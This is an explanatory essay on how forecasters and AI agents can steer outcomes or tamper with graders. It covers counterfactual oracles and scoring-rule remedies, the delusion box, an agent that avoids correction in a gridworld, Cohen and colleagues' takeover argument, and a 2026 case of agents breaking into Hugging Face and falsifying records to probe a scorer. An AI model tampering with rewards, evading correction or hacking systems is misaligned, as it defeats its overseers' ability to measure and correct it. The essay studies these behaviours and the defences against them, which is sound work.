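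Retraining a model to match outcomes can still leave the world in a bad state. In the bank example, a model that starts by forecasting less than a 50% chance of a run settles at 20%, and one that starts above 50% settles at 95%. The starting forecast determines whether a run is likely, and a good accuracy record wouldn't show that another honest forecast was available.

John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a forecasting system wouldn't steer events by default. Its model of the world might include itself, but it wouldn't treat that part specially, and it couldn't know its prediction before working it out. Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that training favours simple models. A system that has to represent its own behaviour could save space by using the same machinery to make predictions and to predict itself, and it would then recognise its forecasts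 as its own. Maxwell answered that ordinary training data aren't about the system, so it would have to learn about itself as it learns about anything else.

Lukas Finnveden drew a more useful distinction in the same discussion, based on whether forecasts affect the data used to score them. If they do, training can select a model that finds self-consistent forecasts, because those come true. Training doesn't select for this if developers use only data that the model can't affect and then stop updating the model. For example, Turtel and colleagues trained their model on questions that had already resolved, so its forecasts couldn't change the answers.

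Influence can also build up between a system and its users, even if neither is looking for a self-fulfilling forecast. Demski described someone who often asks the system what he will do and tends to follow its answer. His behaviour becomes a little more predictable, the system learns the new pattern, and its next answers influence him further.

Hudson lists other ways steering could arise. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep whichever systems have the best live records, which would favour a system that always gives a 100% forecast about the charity. A model trained on historical data might keep optimising for a good score after deployment, when it has information that it can affect events. A future training method that doesn't rely on gradual adjustments might reward influence directly. We can't infer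 from these mechanisms how often steering will occur.

### Removing the reward for influence

If nobody reads a forecast, it can't affect the event through its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this idea to design a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. On a small, random share of occasions, the designers hide its answer from everyone and have an automated program score it once the outcome is known. Otherwise, they give the system a reward of zero and shut it down before anyone reads the answer.

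The oracle's reward therefore depends only on answers that nobody reads, so with a proper scoring rule it does best by giving the probability of the event when nobody reads the forecast. Suppose the charity has a 40% chance of success if no forecast is published. The oracle reports 40%. If Ann's manager publishes this forecast, the probability rises to 50%, so readers get a forecast that is 10 percentage points too low.

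Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise make 6, a forecast of 6 is correct as long as no one reads it, but publishing it raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would still be correct after publication, is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden but not when they were published.

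For warnings, it may be right for an oracle to describe what would happen if it gave no warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want to hear about dangers that they can then prevent. Such an answer is much less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after it is published.

The design also requires that the scoring program resist manipulation and that the outcome become known even when the oracle's answer is hidden. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, the designers must be willing to test it without seeing the oracle's answer in those cases. They also can't ask a second oracle whenever the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first might anticipate this and describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

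A different approach is to publish the forecast but stop paying for predictability. Boeken and colleagues do this by estimating the loss from chance and subtracting it. If Ann gives the same forecast r for n similar campaigns and a share s of them succeed, her loss is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals (q − r)², which is zero for an honest report. Suppose Ann reports 100% for ten campaigns and eight succeed. Her loss is 0.04 − 0.16/9 = 0.022. Over many such groups, she would average 0.04 by reporting 100% and zero by reporting 80%.

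This also removes the reward for causing a bank run, because forecasts of 20% and 95% both have an expected loss of zero. But the designer needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and conditions. Each presidential election happens only once, so the method can't separate Ann's error from chance.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasting and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation within the model.

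### Forecasts that guide decisions

A forecast often affects an event because someone acts on it. In those cases, forecasters can give a separate probability for each possible action. In the example from Boeken and colleagues, the single Covid-19 forecast could never be right, but it can be right to forecast that cases will surge without social distancing and won't surge with it. This pair of forecasts affects which option the government chooses, but not what happens to cases under each option.

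The actions have to be described in enough detail. In Hudson's example of a professor choosing a restaurant, forecasts that cover only the restaurants can still affect which dish she orders, and so whether she enjoys the meal.

These forecasts create another opportunity for manipulation. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described it in 2010 with an example that Hudson retells, as do Boeken and colleagues. Suppose a manager will launch whichever of two products Ann rates more likely to succeed. Product A has a 50% chance of success, and product B has a 25% chance. If Ann is honest, he launches A and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she reports 20% for A and 25% for B, he launches B and her expected loss is 0.19. Her forecast for B is accurate, and nobody will discover the lie about A because A never reaches the market.

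Othman and Sandholm proved that when a decision maker consults one forecaster and always picks the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can stop the forecaster from gaining by misreporting to influence the decision. In 2011, Chen and colleagues showed that the forecaster no longer gains by misreporting if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides the score by the probability of choosing the action taken.

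Suppose the manager launches the product with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If he launches the product with the worse forecast, he multiplies Ann's loss by ten. Each product's loss then counts in full on average, whichever one he prefers. Ann's expected total loss is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 if she is honest and 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53 if she reports 20% for A, so lying no longer lowers her expected loss.

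The manager has to go through with the unlikely choice when it comes up. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know those probabilities, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. But smaller chances mean rarer and larger adjustments. If the manager launches the worse product one time in 1,000, he must multiply the loss by 1,000 when he does. A model in training would need a lot of data to learn from such rare events.

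The manager can avoid randomising by paying the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. Boeken and colleagues prove that he can add a small proper score to this payment, as long as the score's range is smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the difference here is 0.25, so he could add 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss). Ann then expects 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 if she is honest and 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 if she steers him to B.

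This works well when the manager wants something he can measure, such as sales. It is harder to use when he cares about many things, because he has to put a value on every outcome in advance. He also needs to know roughly how far apart the actions are before he sees the forecasts.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes rewarding each forecaster with her own score minus the average score of her rivals. Making the event more predictable then raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains from it.

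Suppose the charity publishes the average of Ann's and Ben's reports. If both say 60%, they tie. If Ann says 100% instead, the average is 80% and the true probability becomes 70%. The loss from chance is the same for both, so it cancels out. Ann's loss from inaccuracy is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.01, so she finishes 0.08 behind.

Competition also works when the manager chooses between products, if he trusts the more favourable forecast for each one. Suppose Ben honestly gives A 50% and Ann gives it 20%. The manager still launches A because of Ben's forecast, and Ann does worse than Ben by 0.09. If both had given A 20%, either could have gained 0.09 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing only her own report, the manager takes his preferred action and gets honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat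 all forecasters alike and all outcomes alike, only this kind of relative scoring can guarantee that result.

The proof assumes that all forecasters know the same true probabilities. If they don't, one of them may gain by steering the decision towards a subject she knows better. Suppose Ann and Ben both know that A has a 50% chance, but only Ann knows that B's chance is 25%, while Ben thinks it is 40%. The manager averages their reports and launches whichever has the higher average. If Ann falsely reports 0% for A, its average falls to 25%, below B's 32.5%, so he launches B. Ann then beats Ben by about 0.02, whereas they would have tied on A.

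Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training method that deliberately let models learn from how their forecasts affected the decision. Without competition, models became more accurate about whichever action was chosen but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results both kept rising. Some competing forecasts came from a single model with different parts randomly switched off so that the forecasts could disagree, and this didn't lead to dishonesty. Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer the decision. Because the training method made steering learnable by design, the simulation tests competition as a remedy but doesn't show that ordinary training would produce steering.

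### Traders who can influence the event

So far Ann has influenced events only through what readers do with her forecasts, but she might also act on an event herself. Suppose she believes a shipment has a 70% chance of arriving on time, and the firm charges her $100 times her Brier loss. An honest report costs her $21 on average. If she can spend $10 to make the shipment late, she can report 0% and save $11 on average. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions research on "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which reward forecasters for influencing events only in ways that benefit whoever pays for the forecasts.

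In a prediction market, a trader profits when events turn out differently from what the price implied, so she gains most by causing something that others think unlikely. If shares that pay $1 cost 5 cents, she can buy 10,000 of them for $500 and receive $10,000 if she brings the event about. Unlike Ann, who gained from making the charity's success easier to predict, this trader gains from surprising everyone else. Relative scoring doesn't remove her incentive, because her rivals don't know what she is about to do.

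Some influence of this kind is legal and useful. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* mentions an investor named Loeb, who buys shares in troubled companies, replaces inefficient managers and profits if the companies recover. But a chief executive could bet against her own company and then ruin it, which is one reason for laws against insider trading. In 2003, fear of worse interference helped end a US Defense Department plan for a market that might have let traders bet on terrorist attacks. The Pentagon cancelled the plan after a public outcry, so it provides no evidence of what traders would have done.

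The best-known suspected case on PredictIt, a site for betting on US politics, involved a poll of doubtful origin. In July 2017, an unknown organisation called Delphi Analytica reported that the singer Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan by 30% to 26%. Its website had appeared eight days before the supposed polling began. After the poll came out, the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70, according to the news site FiveThirtyEight, as recounted by Sempere and Lawsen.

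The publication and the price movement are well documented, but the motive is not. In a chat room for PredictIt users, someone who claimed to have founded Delphi Analytica boasted about the publicity. Michael McDonald, a political scientist, believed that those responsible mainly wanted attention but also wanted to move the market. Delphi Analytica's representative denied wanting to move the market. The accounts don't identify anyone who profited from the fall in price.

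It is also uncertain whether the poll affected the race itself. Kid Rock shared the results and later said he would take a "hard look" at running, but he might have said that without the poll. The case is therefore good evidence that a dubious poll can move a market, but much weaker evidence that traders changed a political event for profit.

A second organisation, CSP Polling, claimed to have polled several US elections in 2017 and kept publishing after FiveThirtyEight identified it as fake. An article in the *Michigan Law Review* argued that traders might reasonably act on such polls because prices move quickly. That explains how a fake poll could mislead people, but it doesn't show that CSP's polls changed a price or an election result.

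The organisers of Replication Markets found more direct evidence of manipulation. The project asked people to predict whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Repeat studies take a long time, so the project also paid people according to an estimate calculated from all participants' answers. A large enough group could move that estimate towards its own answers. The organisers discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys in one round. They said it would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though less than they had feared.

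## Can an agent alter the grader or the record of the result?

The people who attacked Replication Markets targeted the estimate that decided their pay, not the studies themselves. An agent that wants a better score can target the event, the measurement of the event, or the rule that turns the measurement into a reward.

Suppose Ann bets that the temperature at an airport will reach 22°C tomorrow, and a website settles the bet using one thermometer. She can't warm the whole airport, but she could warm the thermometer, or hack the website and change a reading of 18 to 22.

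| Target | Ann's weather bet | A language model asked to fix a program |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Warm the air | Fix the program, as asked |
| Measurement | Warm the thermometer | Make a failed test show up as a pass |
| Rule | Lower the threshold to 18°C | Edit the grading script so that anything gets full marks |

*Reward tampering* means earning high reward by altering the grader, its inputs or the record of the result, so the term covers the last two rows. A model that prints answers it found in a test file exploits the test without altering it, which is reward hacking but not tampering. A proper scoring rule does not protect against tampering. If Ann forecasts 100% and then makes the thermometer read 22°C, her Brier loss is zero.

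### A thermometer in Paris

Something like Ann's scheme may have happened in 2026. On 15 April, the recorded temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose higher than anywhere else in Paris. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an anonymous Polymarket user who had bet on a high of 22°C collected $21,398, and meteorologists concluded that the rise could not have been natural. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that there were two such spikes within a month and that gamblers apparently won thousands of dollars each time.

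Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data, inspected the station and filed a police complaint alleging tampering with an automated data system. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) also reports that these contracts attracted more than double the usual betting on Paris temperatures that month.

Engadget attributes the hairdryer allegation to The Telegraph. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) also mentions a lighter and a lucky coincidence as possible explanations. Heavy betting on days with unnatural readings points to interference more than to a faulty sensor, but it doesn't show who was responsible. The police were still investigating in late April.

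Whatever the cause, the contract had an obvious weakness, because a bettor could profit by heating the thermometer. Forecasters have no reason to do that, so a thermometer can be good enough for them and still be a poor way to settle bets.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. If the reward is part of what it observes, the agent can set the reward to the maximum and keep it there.

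The agent may not be sure that it has such a box. Let P be the probability it gives to having one, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at worst 0 when it doesn't, so it expects at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most P × r + (1 − P). The first figure is larger whenever

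P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure. These are upper limits, and the agent will try the box when it is less sure if it has little to lose by trying.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents that don't seek reward. An agent whose goal is to observe a particular result can fake the observation if that is quicker than achieving the result. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly can replace them with something predictable, much as Ann could improve her score by making the charity's success more certain. The agent that seeks knowledge is the only one that mostly avoids the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

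An agent that has taken over its own reward may still be harmful. Once it has guaranteed itself the maximum reward, it can lose that reward only if something interferes with it or with its means of controlling the reward. Ring and Orseau show that, in a simplified case where others can rewrite the agent's code, the best reward-seeking agent acts exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. Their agents are ideal planners with unlimited computing power, so the argument shows what maximising reward would imply but doesn't predict what any existing system will do.

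### Rocks, diamonds and causal diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, which is the rule, from tampering with its inputs, as the delusion box does. It analyses both with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The designer wants the agent to affect its reward through the state of the world. If another path runs through the reward function, the agent may have a reason to tamper with that function, though the diagram can't prove that it has one.

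The paper's main example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program mistakenly gives a reward of +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the two rewards itself by stepping on certain squares.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. After the correction, the agent can earn at most 1 point per step, by putting the diamond in the goal area. If it avoids the user and collects the rocks, it earns 2 per step. If it avoids the user, makes diamonds worth +1 as well and collects everything, it earns 3. Given enough time, an agent that plans for the highest total reward will choose the last option.

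Avoiding the user counts as tampering too. The agent leaves a faulty rule in place by blocking the feedback that would have repaired it.

### Would a capable agent take over its reward?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably look for a way to alter the grader or the record. Suppose a system controls a greenhouse and receives a reward whenever a thermometer reads 22°C. Its experience is equally consistent with being rewarded for a warm greenhouse and being rewarded for a thermometer reading of 22°C. It could test which one earns the reward by warming only the thermometer. If the reward arrives, the system doesn't need to warm the greenhouse.

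If the designers notice and withhold the reward, the agent learns that a high reading isn't enough to earn it. But the agent can still model its goal as the reward itself, however it arrives. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute that model, because everything the agent learns about its goal comes through the reward.

Writing in The Conversation, they draw a drastic conclusion, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent that controls its reward still has a reason to stop people from taking that control away, as in Ring and Orseau's survival result. A later essay by one of the authors, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, says that the conclusion follows from six assumptions about an agent that plans over the long term in an unfamiliar environment. In outline,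 they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal that its designers intended.
4. It can test the competing goals cheaply.
5. Its possible actions include some way to take control of the reward.
6. It can usually defeat people who try to stop it.

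Some of these depend on where the agent works. A program that can only choose chess moves does not meet the fifth, while one that can run code on the computer that scores it may. The fourth fails if a single suspicious experiment would get the agent shut down. The sixth matters for the claim about humanity's survival, but an agent could interfere with its reward even if the sixth does not hold.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and have concerns about all of them. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes has little reason to run a long campaign to control its reward, but it is also less useful for long projects. An agent that imitates people will tamper about as rarely as people do. *Quantilization* lets an agent perform somewhat better than an imitator by choosing at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the actions a person might take. If people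 would tamper once in a million actions, this agent would tamper at most once in 100,000. It would also miss better plans that people would hardly ever choose.

### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

The third assumption is the most disputed. Cohen and colleagues begin with an agent that treats reward as information about what to pursue, but training may not produce such an agent.

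Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the best-known argument against assuming that a model trained with reward will seek reward. When a model earns a reward for fixing a program, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computation led to the fix, such as reading the error message or checking unusual inputs. That computation does not have to refer to reward. The result could be a model whose goal is to produce working programs, or one with many useful habits. A 2023 note limits the essay's claims to training methods that adjust the policy directly, without a separate model of the environment.

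The essay calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. Suppose a model trained to fix programs finds that the grader is broken. The model can fix the program and score nothing, or leave the program alone and set its own score to the maximum. A reward optimizer would change the score, whereas a model whose goal is working programs would fix the program.

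In a later defence of the essay, Turner separates this from *specification gaming*, which is finding an unintended way to satisfy the test. He thinks nearly all the reward hacking seen so far is specification gaming, and he predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He says a published result would prove him wrong if it showed a trained system choosing reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations, and trying to influence the reward signal itself. The behaviour must come from standard training, not from instructions or examples that tell the system to maximise reward.

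Turner has also withdrawn part of his original argument. He had reasoned that a system has no concept of reward early in training, so training can't strengthen the goal of getting it. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and they may pick up the stereotype that clever AI systems pursue it. He now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects them not to arise spontaneously.

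The reply has another gap, because a training method that doesn't plan can still produce a model that does, and that model might plan for reward. An agent with quite different goals might also take control of its reward to stop further training from changing those goals. Turner shows that reward seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, which rules out the simplest arguments for it. Experiments are needed to find out how likely it is in language models.

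### What models have done

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model in stages towards changing its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

A rate that low is evidence against a strong general desire for reward, since the model had plenty of opportunities to tamper. It is weaker evidence that tampering would stay rare if training then rewarded it. In the growth model used earlier for copied test answers, a behaviour that starts at this rate takes about 120 updates to reach half of all attempts in the fast version, and about 30,000 in the slow one.

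More recent agents have put much more effort into influencing their scores. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

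Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified because of mistakes in the test. They soon found a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they put a lot of effort into getting around that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented one.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick or tamper with it. Other reasons were to get solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. More than 7% of the transcripts contained some false output, though every case the investigators saw was a small and obvious test. They saw no agent succeed in changing the original transcripts.

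About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the shared message board, or 58%, joined the attack. This rate doesn't apply to agents in general, because agents mostly found the board while looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so those that joined were at most 3.5% of the total. But a larger share might have joined if more agents had found the board.

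The incident gives some support to Cohen and colleagues' first two assumptions. The agents formed detailed theories about their scorer, although an important one was wrong, and some risked failing their own task to gather information. The agents' motives are less clear. Turner's test requires a choice between completing the task and earning the score, and an agent given an impossible task doesn't have that choice. The investigators inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, and Turner warns that when a model writes about getting a high reward, it may only mean doing well.

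The evidence also has practical limits. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation could cover, and it could redact the report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

METR reported in June 2026, before the incident, that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. It knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. So there is good evidence that current agents will interfere with a grader to pass a task, but little evidence that they pursue reward over the long term, as Cohen and colleagues' argument requires.

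### Protecting the measurement

The simplest protection is to keep the grader where the agent can't reach it. If the scoring script is in the folder that a model is editing, the model can raise its score by changing the script instead of improving its work. A developer can give the model a copy of the tests and calculate the reward elsewhere with the original. This is worth doing now, but Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to keep working as agents become more capable.

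Using several independent sources makes tampering more expensive. Suppose a false reading would earn Ann $20,000, and heating a thermometer costs $2,000 and works 80% of the time. With one thermometer, she expects to make 0.8 × $20,000 − $2,000 = $14,000. If the website uses the median of three, she has to heat two and expects to make 0.64 × $20,000 − $4,000 = $8,800. She still expects to make $192 with seven thermometers, but she expects to lose money with nine. A large enough bet would require more than nine to deter her.

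The median matters because Ann could raise an average of nine readings by 2°C by heating a single thermometer by 18°C. The sources also have to stay independent until the payout, because if all nine readings pass through one database, she only has to alter one record. Nine thermometers spread across Paris would not measure the temperature at the airport, so the website would be settling a slightly different bet.

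A website can also delay payment while it audits some of the results. Suppose audits always catch tampering, which otherwise always works. If getting caught only cancels Ann's winnings, the website has to audit 90% of contracts to make tampering unprofitable. If she also has to pay a $100,000 fine, auditing 15% is enough. But it is hard to fine an anonymous user like the winner in Paris. The website could demand a deposit, but that would also burden honest traders, and the delay would make everyone wait for their money.

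During training, a delayed audit may find tampering only after the algorithm has reinforced it. Penalties can also fail if audits miss too much tampering. If honest work averages 0.3 points, and tampering scores 1 point when the audit misses it and −1 when the audit catches it, tampering has the higher average score unless the audit catches at least 35% of cases. Even then, a model that learns to tamper only in ways the audit misses will score higher than an honest one.

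### Removing the reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues prefer to change the goal so that the agent gains nothing from altering the rule. The table applies their designs to the grid with two rocks and one diamond.

| How the agent judges its plans | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| By the total reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects everything | Tampers |
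| By the current rule, allowing for how a new rule would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| By the current rule, as if that rule would also guide its later actions | Accepts the correction and collects the diamond | Doesn't protect the rule from accidental changes |
| By its best estimate of what the user wants | Visits the user to find out, then collects the diamond | The designer must specify how feedback relates to what the user wants |
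| By the rule the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects the diamond | May take a lot of computation and may ignore real corrections |

In the third design, the agent chooses each action as if the current rule would last forever. Neither changing the rule nor avoiding the user would raise any plan's score under the current rule, so the agent has no reason to do either. The proof assumes that the rule affects only the agent's choices. That would be false if, for instance, other people could read the rule and used it to decide whether to cooperate with the agent.

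The last design uses the feedback the user would have given if the agent had not tried to influence her. It resembles the counterfactual oracle, whose reward depends only on answers that nobody reads. This design and the fourth both still give the agent a reason to seek more information about the rule. That is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get the information.

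An agent that leaves the rule alone could still tamper with the measurement, for example by warming the thermometer in the greenhouse. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes defining the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent whose goal is a warm greenhouse, and whose model covers how thermometers work, would predict that heating the thermometer won't warm the plants. This works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard argues that an agent with an inaccurate model, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, would have simpler problems.

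These designs are also hard to apply to current language models. They assume an agent that evaluates its plans using an explicit goal, which the designer can write down or replace. GRPO and similar methods adjust a model's answers according to the rewards those answers receive, which leaves the developer no such goal to edit.
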